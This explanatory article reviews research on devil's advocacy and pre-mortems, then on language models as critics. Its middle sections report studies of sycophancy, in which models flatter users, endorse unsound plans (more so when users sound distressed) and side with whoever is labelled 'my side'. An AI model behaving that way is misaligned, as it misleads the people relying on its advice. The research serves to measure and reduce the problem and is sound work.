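# Language models as devil's advocates and pre-mortem generators

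## Devil's advocacy, pre-mortems and considering the opposite before language models

Devil's advocacy, the pre-mortem and considering the opposite are techniques that get people to look for faults in a judgement they have already reached. Psychologists and management researchers have studied such techniques since the late 1960s, mostly in laboratories and occasionally in working organisations. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write objections to almost any plan or argument within seconds, and people have begun asking them for objections they used to get from colleagues. An AI critic is a language model that someone uses to produce objections, counterarguments or failure scenarios. How well the older techniques worked when only people used them is a partial guide to what to expect of an AI critic, but there is less evidence on that than the techniques'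 popularity suggests.

*Bias Busters*, a McKinsey Quarterly series on decision-making for executives, describes a project team whose parking app for a large city had a troubled launch. Financing and system updates had run late, nobody had configured the app for every computing platform, and parking sensors in some parts of the city failed to communicate with the central servers. These were ordinary problems, but every step of the plan had looked plausible at the approval meeting, and teams tend to be most harmonious at the start of a project.

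Part of the trouble is each member's confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and credit evidence that supports what one already believes. A manager who favours the app will remember the district where the sensors worked, and may read a supplier's vague delivery date as good news. The rest is social. People who see a problem often keep it to themselves because an objection at that stage sounds disloyal. According to McKinsey Quarterly, they often hold back even when the leader asks for honest criticism. Gary Klein, the psychologist who devised the pre-mortem, demonstrated this at a conference in Orlando in 2022. He gave a workshop audience time to review the agenda, then asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott (2023), who was in the room, had noticed oddities in the order of events.

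Each technique addresses these obstacles differently. People who consider the opposite follow an instruction to think of reasons why their current judgement might be wrong. A member of the parking team could do this alone and silently before voting. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the favoured view, whether or not they believe the objection. The title comes from the Catholic Church, where an official once argued against candidates for sainthood. Because objecting is the advocate's job, colleagues have less reason to see the objection as disloyal. Authentic dissent (disagreement from a person who holds the dissenting view) lacks this protection. In a pre-mortem, people assume that the plan has already failed and explain why.

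### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) reported the standard experiments on individual judgement in *Considering the opposite*. They started from an idea they traced to Francis Bacon, that people go wrong because they fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. If so, sincerely wanting to be fair will not help much, because it does not bring those possibilities to mind.

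Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 participants to test whether considering the opposite corrects bias. One examined how people evaluate new evidence on social issues, where they tend to find a study convincing if it agrees with their opinion and flawed if it does not. The other examined how people test an impression of someone's personality. A person who suspects that a stranger is outgoing will tend to ask about parties rather than evenings at home, and so collects answers that fit. The researchers explicitly told some participants to consider the opposite, gave others materials that made the opposite possibility more conspicuous, and told a comparison group to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the appeal to fairness did.

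The result with the altered materials matters most for using AI as a critic. It helped participants to be shown the opposing possibilities, without having to think of them on their own. This is some reason to think that outside objections can substitute for ones a person should have thought of, though text from a language model differs from a redesigned questionnaire.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer later tried the technique on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just heard. They reasoned that an anchor brings to mind knowledge consistent with it, so listing reasons why the anchor is inappropriate should bring back the contrary knowledge. In a real-world setting, experts who listed arguments against the anchor were less affected by it. A second study found that the effects of the anchor and the counterarguments were additive, which suggests that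 considering the opposite offsets an anchor's influence without removing it. The experts' experience had evidently not protected them from anchoring, so teams that consider themselves too experienced for the exercise may still need it.

### Devil's advocacy

Management research on devil's advocacy developed alongside research on a related method, dialectical inquiry. A devil's advocate criticises a plan. In dialectical inquiry, as Macmillan defines it in a textbook chapter on group communication, members also propose a countersolution. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of such methods in the fifty years after Richard Mason's founding paper of 1969. The case and field studies, whose participants were mostly practising managers, support dialectical inquiry, while the experiments, which relied mostly on groups of students,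 favour devil's advocacy.

Fjermestad suspects that leadership explains some of the gap, since managers with real authority took part in the field studies and the laboratory studies had no equivalent. The tasks also differed. One family of experiments asked participants to predict an outcome from several imperfect cues, which gives the researcher a right answer to score against but doesn't much resemble decision-making in a boardroom. Results also varied with whether participants took an active or passive part in the conflict. This matters for AI critics because many of their users will only read what the model has written.

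Charles Schwenk pooled the results of the experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that it found individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. Valacich and Schwenk likewise describe two decades of research in which both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improved group performance compared with "nonconflictual, expert-based approaches", which means taking expert advice that nobody challenges. That is a weak baseline, and a team that already argues freely might gain less.

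Groups, unlike individuals, also have to pool what their members know. *Uncovering hidden profiles* tested devil's advocacy on teams in a hidden profile, a situation in which each member holds a clue that nobody else has and the team can identify the best option only by combining these clues. Teams often fail at this because they talk about what they all already know, and an advocate who attacks the favoured option does not necessarily bring out the unshared clues. In *Improving deliberation*, a chapter of an online book on decision-making, Collins calls the research on devil's advocates mixed. That seems fair for groups, but the case for devil's advocacy is stronger for individuals who would otherwise hear no challenge at all.

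### How a pre-mortem runs

Klein set out the procedure in his book *The Power of Intuition* (2003), and the US National Weather Service condensed it into a handout for its own staff, NWS's *The Pre‐Mortem*. The steps are these:

1. Everyone becomes familiar with the plan. The team then meets for about an hour, each person with a few sheets of paper.
2. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces that the plan has failed, completely and embarrassingly. The ball does not show why.
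3. Each person takes three minutes to write down all the reasons they can think of for the failure.
4. Each person in turn shares one item, and a facilitator writes it on a whiteboard. The team keeps going round until every list is empty.
5. The team deals with the two or three items of greatest concern and sets a further meeting for the others.
6. Every three or four months the team takes the list out again, to stay alert to problems that may be emerging.

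Several of these details are meant to keep people from staying silent. People write before they talk, so the first speaker cannot set the agenda for everyone else. They then go round the room one item at a time, so junior members can be heard without interrupting anybody. At a technology company described in McKinsey Quarterly, the project leader also went first, to show that the meeting was about honest disclosure. The team was planning an analytics system for an aviation programme, and after three rounds the largest worries on the whiteboard were organisational: getting resources and senior sign-offs in time, and winning over people who did not want to learn a new system.

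Klein argues for starting from failure because people who merely ask what might go wrong still assume, without noticing, that the plan will work, which narrows their search for problems. He also distinguishes the pre-mortem from a red team, a group of outsiders whose task is to attack a plan. Red teams are expensive, so they seldom meet more than once.

A pre-mortem can bring out what team members know but have not said. In one of Klein's cases, a military project was developing algorithms for people who plan air campaigns, and a team member who had been silent until then said that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. It emerged that the developers knew of a shortcut and had been reluctant to mention it. Collins, in *The premortem*, retells the case along with another, in which nobody had mentioned an approaching corporate review during a 90-minute kick-off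 meeting. In both cases, someone present already knew the decisive fact. An outsider, human or machine, can help a team imagine failures that none of its members had thought of, but it can reveal what they already know only if someone tells it.

### What the experiments on pre-mortems measured

The figure most often cited for pre-mortems is 30%, which comes from a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Klein wrote in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, as Collins quotes him, that they had shown people get 30% better at naming the correct reasons for an outcome when they imagine it as a fact. Collins went back to the study and found that participants who imagined that an event had certainly happened produced about 30% more reasons for it than participants who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were good or correct,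 so some of the extra ones may have been padding.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins ran the first well-known comparison of the pre-mortem with other methods in 2010. They gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak and divided them among five conditions, including the pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed lowered confidence in it by about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then generated solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem condition. Veinott and her co-authors thought the initial drop occurred because students treated the failure as certain and focused narrowly on reasons for it.

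In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott replicated the effect in a smaller sample of 53 students, who judged a plan for changing passwords after a security breach at their university. Those who imagined failure lost much more confidence than those who imagined success or did a filler task (d = 0.81, about four-fifths of a standard deviation). In a second experiment with 43 students, people who did the pre-mortem alone lost about as much confidence as people who did it in groups. This gives no sign that a pre-mortem needs a group, though so small a sample could easily miss a real difference.

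All these students reported how confident they felt. A drop in confidence is an improvement only if they had been too confident, and an exercise that weakens confidence in a sound plan does harm. Neither experiment carried out the plan to see who had been right.

For that reason the most informative study is a 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff. It used a historical case, so the researchers knew which hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic risks ("black swans") people had missed at the time. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same proposal and recommend changes. The proposal was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously carried only a contact fuse. A panel of senior faculty members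 scored the results without knowing which technique had produced them. A risk counted as a quality risk if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

Collins reports that the pre-mortem teams identified significantly more quality risks, recommended more effective changes to the plan and more often identified the historical black swans. This comes closer than anything in the earlier work to showing that the technique yields better objections, not just more of them. The small sample calls for some caution, since 101 people in teams of four to six make between 17 and 25 teams, or roughly ten for each technique. The pre-mortem also did not do better on every test. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the dissertation behind the article, Gallop claims that it was superior to brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests.

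*Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports the least comfortable results. They ran a pilot and three pre-registered studies (with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance), with 2,345 people in all. Participants predicted basketball play-offs (937 people), made fantasy football predictions (708), set themselves a health goal (615) or estimated how many anagrams they would solve (85). Some then imagined a bad outcome and listed at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good outcome and explained it (a "preparade"), imagined an outcome that the researchers left open, or did no exercise.

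The pre-mortem again reduced overconfidence. It also led people to blame their imagined failure more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, than on their own skill or effort, especially compared with the preparade. The groups did not differ in whether they took steps to improve their results, such as doing research or updating a prediction. The two findings fit together, since a person who expects to fail through bad luck has nothing to fix. Much of what decides a basketball game does lie outside a forecaster's control, and the participants were individuals thinking about their own performance, not teams examining a shared plan. But someone working alone with an AI critic is in much the same position as Gandhi's participants, without colleagues who might point out that a problem, such as the schedule, was their own doing.

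Reports from working organisations show a similar gap between finding problems and acting on them. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams with 68 members that held pre-mortems early in a year-long project. On average, the teams came up with 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to mitigate them. Excessive complexity in the game was among their main worries, but few teams scaled back their designs. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), guessed that the exercise would seldom lead anyone to abandon a plan but would probably lead to beneficial adjustments, which he thought well worth having for so little effort. A task team at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility, reached a more enthusiastic verdict after reviewing 39 pre-mortems from almost eight years of use, and EFCOG,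 an association of contractors at US energy facilities, published it as a best practice. The site had already adopted the technique and liked it, so the review is more a record of experience than a test.

### Safety cases and advice

The parking team was defending a plan. Engineers in fields such as aviation and medical devices often have to defend an argument, and a formal one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use; some engineers call it an assurance case. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in a safety case. An invented example fits in three lines:

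- **Claim:** On a hospital ward, this infusion pump never gives a patient more of a drug than the nurse has set.
- **Evidence:** In 2,000 hours of bench tests the pump never exceeded the set dose.
- **Defeater:** The engineers ran every test on mains power, and wards also run the pump on its battery.

The defeater undermines the inference from bench tests to use on the ward, even if the tests went as reported. The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they are prone to confirmation bias, much like the parking team. Looking for defeaters is a devil's advocate's work, except that the structure of the argument shows exactly where an objection has to apply.

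Sometimes the favoured view comes from an AI adviser, a system that recommends a decision, such as whether to grant a loan. Over-reliance is measured as the share of the adviser's wrong recommendations that the user follows, and under-reliance as the share of its right recommendations that the user rejects. If 80 of an adviser's 100 recommendations are right, a loan officer who follows 12 of the 20 wrong ones and rejects 8 of the 80 right ones has an over-reliance of 60% and an under-reliance of 10%.

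Over-reliance and under-reliance both need to be measured because either one alone is easy to eliminate. An officer who rejects every recommendation has no over-reliance but 100% under-reliance. The pre-mortem experiments that measured only confidence have the same problem. Objections that make people doubt good and bad recommendations alike would move them from over-reliance to under-reliance, and measuring their average trust would not reveal the change.

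An AI critic looks well suited to all this work, mainly because it avoids the obstacles that have held people back. A red team is too expensive to call in twice, but a model is cheap enough to use on every draft. A pre-mortem takes an hour of everybody's time and requires colleagues to be in the room, whereas a person working alone can use a model at any hour. Most importantly, a model has no standing in the group to lose. The member of the parking team who doubts the sensors has to consider whether saying so will earn them a reputation for being difficult, hurt their chances of promotion or strain a friendship with the project leader. The practical guide *The pre-mortem* gives this social risk as its main reason for handing the exercise to a machine, but warns that a model will write fluent accounts of failure whether or not the dangers are real.

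## Getting a language model to disagree

People who want objections from an AI critic often start by describing their plan and asking whether it is good. The model tends to approve, even though objecting has no consequences for it. This tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy, and most methods of getting a model to disagree work around it.

### Why models endorse plans

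The usual explanation for why chatbots tend to agree with users is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this stage of training, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. They train a separate reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters slightly favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model will give those answers higher scores.

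*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how further training can increase that lean. In an idealised version of RLHF, the trained model gives an answer y with a probability proportional to p₀(y) × e^(βr(y)), where p₀(y) is the answer's probability before this training, r(y) is its reward, and β measures how hard the developers push for reward. As an invented example, suppose a model endorses a bad plan 40% of the time, and an endorsement gets a reward one point higher than a correction. Endorsement rises to 64% with β at 1 and to 83% with β at 2. A model that had endorsed the plan only 2% of the time would reach just 5% with β at 1. The amplification is strongest where the model was undecided, and models are often undecided about plans.

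Two later papers suggest that human approval only partly explains why language models agree with users. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human comparisons. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the gap was often largest where the user was right. The gap also depended heavily on who was judging. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and slightly negative in a collection designed to capture diverse values.

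In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models for sycophancy after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy it would show after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons. However, larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so human approval may have influenced the small models through those answers.

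Preference training may still make a model more likely to agree with someone who has already settled on a plan. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) measured how much more often a model agrees once the user has announced a choice. In one open model, preference training raised that difference from 19 points to 42.

### How strong the tendency is

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in real conversations. According to figures that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, the classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those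 about spirituality. The two studies' measures differ too much to compare directly, but both concern advice that can't be checked against a known correct answer.

*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, August 2026) is the study closest to the case of a bad plan. The study uses three scenarios in which a user is sure about a premature decision. One user is an office worker who intends to quit and write full time, with about 500 followers, $75 a month from essays and six months' savings. Another wants to borrow money to expand a three-month-old online shop, and the third wants to emigrate without a concrete plan. Each user asks "Good choice, right?" and, after the model replies, demands to hear that it will be fine.

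The researchers presented the same facts in one message, over several unemotional messages, or over several messages that also expressed burnout, loneliness or desperation. Comparing the two longer versions separates the effect of emotion from the effect of conversation length. Six models and six repetitions gave 324 conversations in total. Another model scored the replies from 0 to 100 on eight items, four for encouragement and four for warnings, with 50 meaning an even balance.

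Average endorsement was 12.2 for the single message, 18.6 for the longer unemotional conversation and 31.5 for the emotional one. The first of those increases was not statistically significant, and the 12.9-point increase from emotion was. Five of the six models endorsed the decisions significantly more when the user was distressed:

| Model | Without emotion | With emotion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
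| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 | +22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 | +19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 | +14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 | +13.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 | −3.1 |

On this scale, most of the models still warned more than they encouraged, even in the emotional conversations. Two human coders ranked the replies much as the scoring model did but scored them about 24 points higher, which would put the average emotional conversation near the midpoint. The ranking of models is less certain than the overall effect, because each model's result rests on 18 conversations per condition with invented users. Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted the most, even though it was its vendor's top model.

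### Asking instead of asserting

The easiest remedy is to phrase the plan as a question. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, took 40 debatable questions and rewrote each as a plain statement, a statement of belief and a statement of conviction. Three models answered all the versions. They showed almost no sycophancy when answering the questions. Their sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher on average for the other versions, and rose with the user's certainty.

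The researchers then had a model turn each assertion into a question before answering it. On their statistical scale, where lower means less sycophantic, answers to unchanged assertions scored 1.13, and telling the model not to be sycophantic lowered this to 0.51. Rewriting the assertions as questions within the same conversation lowered it to 0.16, and having a separate model rewrite them lowered it to −0.55. Using a separate model probably works better because the answering model never sees the original assertion.

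Asking a question instead of making an assertion is not enough, though, if the user also states a commitment to one option. Parikh asked 106 models to confirm choices such as a cat's name or a job offer. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average compared with the question alone, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Many recent models resisted a question ending in "right?" but still went along with a stated commitment. The user therefore has to leave out both the assertion and the commitment. Even then, the model gives an assessment, which may be favourable, so a user who wanted a list of objections may not get one.

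### Hiding whose view it is

A model cannot side with its user in a dispute if the prompt does not reveal which side the user is on. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of this information with 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up. The prompts always included both accounts in full and differed only in which was labelled "my side" and which "their side". Swapping the labels shifted GPT-4.1's preference by 9.34 logits, which multiplies the odds of favouring a given party by about 11,000. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B shifted even more. Both models are old by now.

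Asking the models to ignore the labels worked poorly. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it biased against the user. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found a milder version of this problem. Such an instruction reduced by up to 6.5 percentage points the rate at which a user's false belief turned a right answer into a wrong one, but with reasoning switched off, it also changed about a fifth of two models' correct answers to expressions of uncertainty.

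Christian and Mazor did better by giving a fresh copy of the model the same dispute, with the parties renamed as random letters, and then showing the copy's verdict to the original model. The original adopted that verdict in about four cases out of five, though more often when it favoured the user. A user can skip the original model by opening a new conversation and presenting the plan beside a rival one, without saying who prefers which.

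Only partly hiding whose view it is does little to reduce sycophancy. When Dubois and colleagues changed "I believe" to "the user believes", sycophancy fell less than it did with a plain instruction to avoid it, presumably because the model could still tell whose belief it was. A model may also be able to tell that a plan is the user's from the plan itself or from a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

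### Ordering an objection

A user can reliably get objections to a plan, even one the model would otherwise endorse, by telling the model to argue against it, as one would a human devil's advocate. The following example, including the answers, is invented.

A community theatre plans to sell tickets for its summer play only online to save the cost of a box office. Last year, 40% of its audience paid cash at the door.

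- **Neutral request:** "Assess this plan. If you find no serious problem, say so."
- **Answer:** The saving is real, but the plan does not say how the theatre will keep the 40% who paid cash. Opening the box office on two evenings a week would probably be enough.
- **Opposing request:** "Argue that the theatre should not adopt this plan."
- **Answer:** The plan shuts out 40% of the audience. If the website fails on the first day, all sales stop. Volunteers will also lose touch with regular customers.

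Now suppose the theatre agrees to open the box office on two evenings and makes both requests again. The neutral request turns up no serious problem, but the opposing request produces new objections: two evenings are too few, and selling through two channels risks selling the same seat twice. These may be worth a moment's thought, but getting them does not mean that the revised plan is bad, because the model would have objected to any plan.

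Sycophancy is the opposite failure, in which a model objects too little because it agrees with the user. The two kinds of critic differ in what a user can learn from them. Suppose 30% of a theatre's plans are bad and three critics object at the invented rates below.

| Critic | Objects to bad plans | Objects to sound plans | Chance the plan is bad after an objection | Chance the plan is bad after approval |
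|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Sycophantic | 10% | 2% | 68% | 28% |
| Ordered to object | 100% | 100% | 30% | It never approves |

If a language model tends to agree with its user, its approval is almost no evidence that a plan is good, but its rare objections deserve attention. If the user tells the model to object, the fact that it objects is no evidence about whether the plan is bad.

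An objection the model was told to make can still give the user a claim to check. The theatre can look up how many people paid cash last year, and if the figure is right, it doesn't matter why the model brought it up. The user has to check because the way an objection is written is weak evidence of whether it is sound. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, first established which side four models consistently took on 145 subjective questions, then had them argue both sides. The models persuaded a judge (another model) more often when defending their own position. But when a model judge compared the arguments directly, it rated those for the position the models had rejected as better, particularly in clarity and relevance.

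A critic model's own severity ratings help only a little in telling real defects from false alarms. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models reviewed work by other models and rated the severity of the defects they reported. They rated 70.0% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false alarms, some of which may have been real defects that the scoring did not count.

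### Several critics with different roles

A user can offset a one-sided critic by adding a model that argues the other side. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) does this for essay marking. One copy of a model, the Advocate, may discuss only the essay's strengths. Another, the Skeptic, reads the essay and the Advocate's case and may discuss only weaknesses. The user or a further model then weighs the two arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gives some reason to prefer this approach. Models judging claims about Covid and climate became much less accurate when a single model argued for the wrong answer, and their accuracy was steadier when they heard two opposed debaters.

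Carro and colleagues found a significant bias towards whichever debater spoke second, so a user who always lets the Skeptic answer the Advocate favours the Skeptic. The user can avoid this by having both write before either sees the other's text.

Adding more critics on the same side brings less variety than one would expect from their number. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by five companies' models with essays people had written for 195 *New York Times* debates. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. For example, when asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene but no longer trying to be sterile.

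Explicitly asking for varied essays helped. A typical model then covered about half of the distinct human arguments, and the five models together covered 73.9%. The pooled essays included 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8% of those that just one person had made. Those single-author arguments matter most to a team looking for an objection nobody has thought of. The exact percentages may not apply to critiques of plans, because the essays answered public questions.

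Longer exchanges can also become repetitive. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) records a debate in which the claim that art "can be assessed objectively" reappeared as "can be evaluated objectively". Its remedy is a rule asking for a new argument, example, causal mechanism, affected group or trade-off, which is more specific than asking a model to be original. The section on group discussion covers how such critics should take part in live meetings.

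### Supplying facts about the case

Kim and colleagues also found that models tend to support their arguments with general, hedged reasons, whereas people use concrete reasons specific to the topic. Giving the model concrete evidence partly corrects this. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) describes a debating system whose prompt presents evidence retrieved from a database of claims before asking for a counterargument. For the theatre, the equivalent evidence would be last year's sales records, the website's history of failures and the volunteers' rota. A model given these could object that 40% of the audience paid cash, instead of saying only that some customers may prefer to pay cash.

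Giving the model up-to-date facts can also prevent some false objections. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, about 9% of the false alarms raised when one model reviewed a different model's work came from the reviewer's own assumptions. Most of these were false claims that some feature or tool did not exist. A model trained before the theatre's ticketing software came out might make the same mistake.

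Giving a model facts does not guarantee that it will use them or identify which ones are missing. Jadad (2026), in *AI Knows What's Wrong But Cannot Fix It*, describes asking models to evaluate a multi-million-dollar venture after warning them about sycophancy and invented details. One model drew up organisational structures and a market strategy before anyone had established that customers existed. It acknowledged the error when Jadad pointed it out, then repeated it. This is one researcher's series of cases with no comparison group, so it shows that the failure happens but not how often.

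The facts should also be about the plan, not the person. In the Shin study, distressed users supplied the same information as calm ones but received more encouragement. Whoever supplies the facts usually favours the plan, and confirmation bias may lead them to leave out awkward ones, such as the cash sales. It is safer to give the model the complete records than a summary, or to let a colleague who doubts the plan choose the documents.

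## Objections in group discussions: what to challenge and when to speak

The methods so far assume that one person asks for objections and reads them at leisure. In a meeting, members hold different views, and the conversation moves on while the model is still writing. Anyone setting up an AI critic for a group must decide whose view it should challenge, whether it should speak once or join in the discussion, and what should prompt it to speak. Two randomised experiments tested such choices on live groups. In the earlier one, only one of four versions of the critic improved decisions by a statistically significant amount, and that result was barely significant. The later one found a larger improvement, but its model did more than raise objections.

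### Challenging the adviser or the majority

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies groups that take advice from an AI system. Chiang and others had previously found that groups over-rely on an AI adviser more than individuals do. They suspected that some members anchor on the recommendation while others go along to avoid conflict. They thought a devil's advocate might interrupt this, so they built one on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old.

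Participants recruited online predicted whether criminal defendants, drawn from a public dataset, would reoffend within two years. Each profile listed eight facts, including the defendant's age, race, previous offences and latest charge. Every participant first predicted alone. An AI adviser called RiskComp then gave its prediction, the group discussed the case by text chat, and members could change their predictions. The majority's final prediction counted as the group's decision.

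The researchers deliberately biased the adviser by leaving Black defendants with fewer than ten previous adult offences out of its training data. Its accuracy was 48% on such defendants, compared with 66% overall. Participants had little chance to notice the bias, because the eight practice cases included no such defendants and the adviser got six of them right. Each group then judged eight more cases, two from a set on which the adviser was right 37.5% of the time and six from sets on which it was right 62.5% of the time. On average, it gave good advice in only 4.5 of these eight cases.

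The experiment had a two-by-two design. The critic challenged either the adviser's prediction or the one most members had made before the discussion. It either posted three short critiques at the start and nothing afterwards, or took part throughout. Other groups had no critic. In all, 350 people in 120 groups completed the experiment.

Since only two predictions were possible, the choice of target made a difference only when the group and the adviser disagreed:

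| Most members predict | Adviser predicts | Critic of the adviser argues for | Critic of the majority argues for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Reoffending | No reoffending | No reoffending |
| Reoffending | No reoffending | Reoffending | No reoffending |

In the second row, the adviser and the majority disagree, so a critic of either one ends up supporting the other. Neither critic had any information about who was right.

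An interactive critic that answered every message would soon have taken over the chat. After each message from a participant, GPT-3.5 therefore went through up to three steps:

1. **Classify the intent.** The model judged whether the message analysed the case, asked a question or did neither. It continued only if the message contained analysis.
2. **Classify the stance.** The model judged whether the analysis supported the prediction that the critic had to challenge. If not, the critic stayed silent.
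3. **Write the critique.** With the whole discussion so far in its prompt, the model wrote one or two sentences questioning the member's reasoning.

In an invented example, the adviser predicts that a man will reoffend, and the critic's job is to challenge the adviser. The critic doesn't reply to "How old is he?" because it is a question, or to "He's 45, I think he's done with all that" because it disagrees with the adviser. The critic objects to "Four previous offences, he'll be back" because it agrees with the adviser.

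### A small gain in accuracy

Only the interactive critic that challenged the adviser significantly raised accuracy. Groups with this critic scored 0.135 standard deviations higher than groups without a critic (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269, p = 0.047). Because groups judged different cases, the researchers compared each result with those of other groups that had judged the same case, then averaged over each group's eight cases. A right-or-wrong result has a standard deviation of at most about 0.5, so the gain is at most roughly seven percentage points, or about half a case in eight.

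None of the critics significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice, the problem that had prompted the experiment. Groups whose critic spoke once against the adviser followed the adviser somewhat more often when it was right, though the effect fell just short of significance (0.200, p = 0.062). This seems odd, since the critic was arguing against the adviser. Perhaps a group that can easily answer an objection becomes surer of its view, but the result may also be due to chance.

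The accuracy result is uncertain too. The paper compares four critics with the control groups on three outcomes, which makes twelve comparisons. If no critic had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The comparisons overlap, so the real chance is lower. The paper reports no correction for multiple comparisons, and a standard correction for the four accuracy comparisons alone would require a p-value below 0.0125.

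Most of the gain came from the kinds of defendant that were in the adviser's training data (0.122, p = 0.069), not from the cases in which the adviser was weakest. Chiang and colleagues point out that their critic received the adviser's prediction but no information about how the adviser was trained. A critic with that information could have raised the one objection that mattered, that RiskComp had not been trained on defendants like the one in question.

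The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit from challenging the majority. The two critics that did so were tested in only 23 and 17 groups. Even for the larger conditions, the standard error was about 0.07, so the experiment would often have missed an effect smaller than about 0.2. The advantage of challenging the adviser rather than the majority was not significant either (p = 0.064).

The task also limited what a critic of the majority could contribute. All members saw the same eight facts, so an objection could make them weigh the facts again but could not bring out anything a colleague had left unsaid. Challenging the adviser, however, was unusually safe, because the adviser was wrong in 3.5 of the eight cases on average. If the adviser were right 95% of the time, the same critic would nearly always be arguing for the wrong answer.

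### A task that requires members to share what they know

In the later experiment, members did have information to share. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a hidden profile task, in which each member holds clues that the others lack. Two of the researchers had worked on the reoffending experiment, but the later study had no AI adviser, so it does not retest the earlier result.

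Groups of three strangers chose one of three candidates for a professorship. They knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings across ten attributes. All three members saw the ratings for four attributes, such as publications and citations. Each also saw two that the others did not, such as mentorship and teaching. The number of exceptional ratings in view therefore depended on who was looking:

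| Information | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen by everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Seen by member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Seen by member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Seen by member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All ten attributes | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member starts out favouring a different candidate, and only member 1 favours the right one. If members 1 and 2 pool their information, A and B tie at three each. Member 3 can break the tie by mentioning that A is exceptional at collaborations, but has no obvious reason to do so, because C looks best based on the information member 3 has.

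Research suggests that groups fail at hidden-profile tasks because members lose track of the many attributes, quiet members never say what they know, and the group settles on an early favourite. Córdova and colleagues gave a language model a way to address each problem. It could summarise the discussion, nudge someone who had contributed little, or play devil's advocate against an emerging consensus. They call the model a facilitator, and it acts as an AI critic only when it plays devil's advocate.

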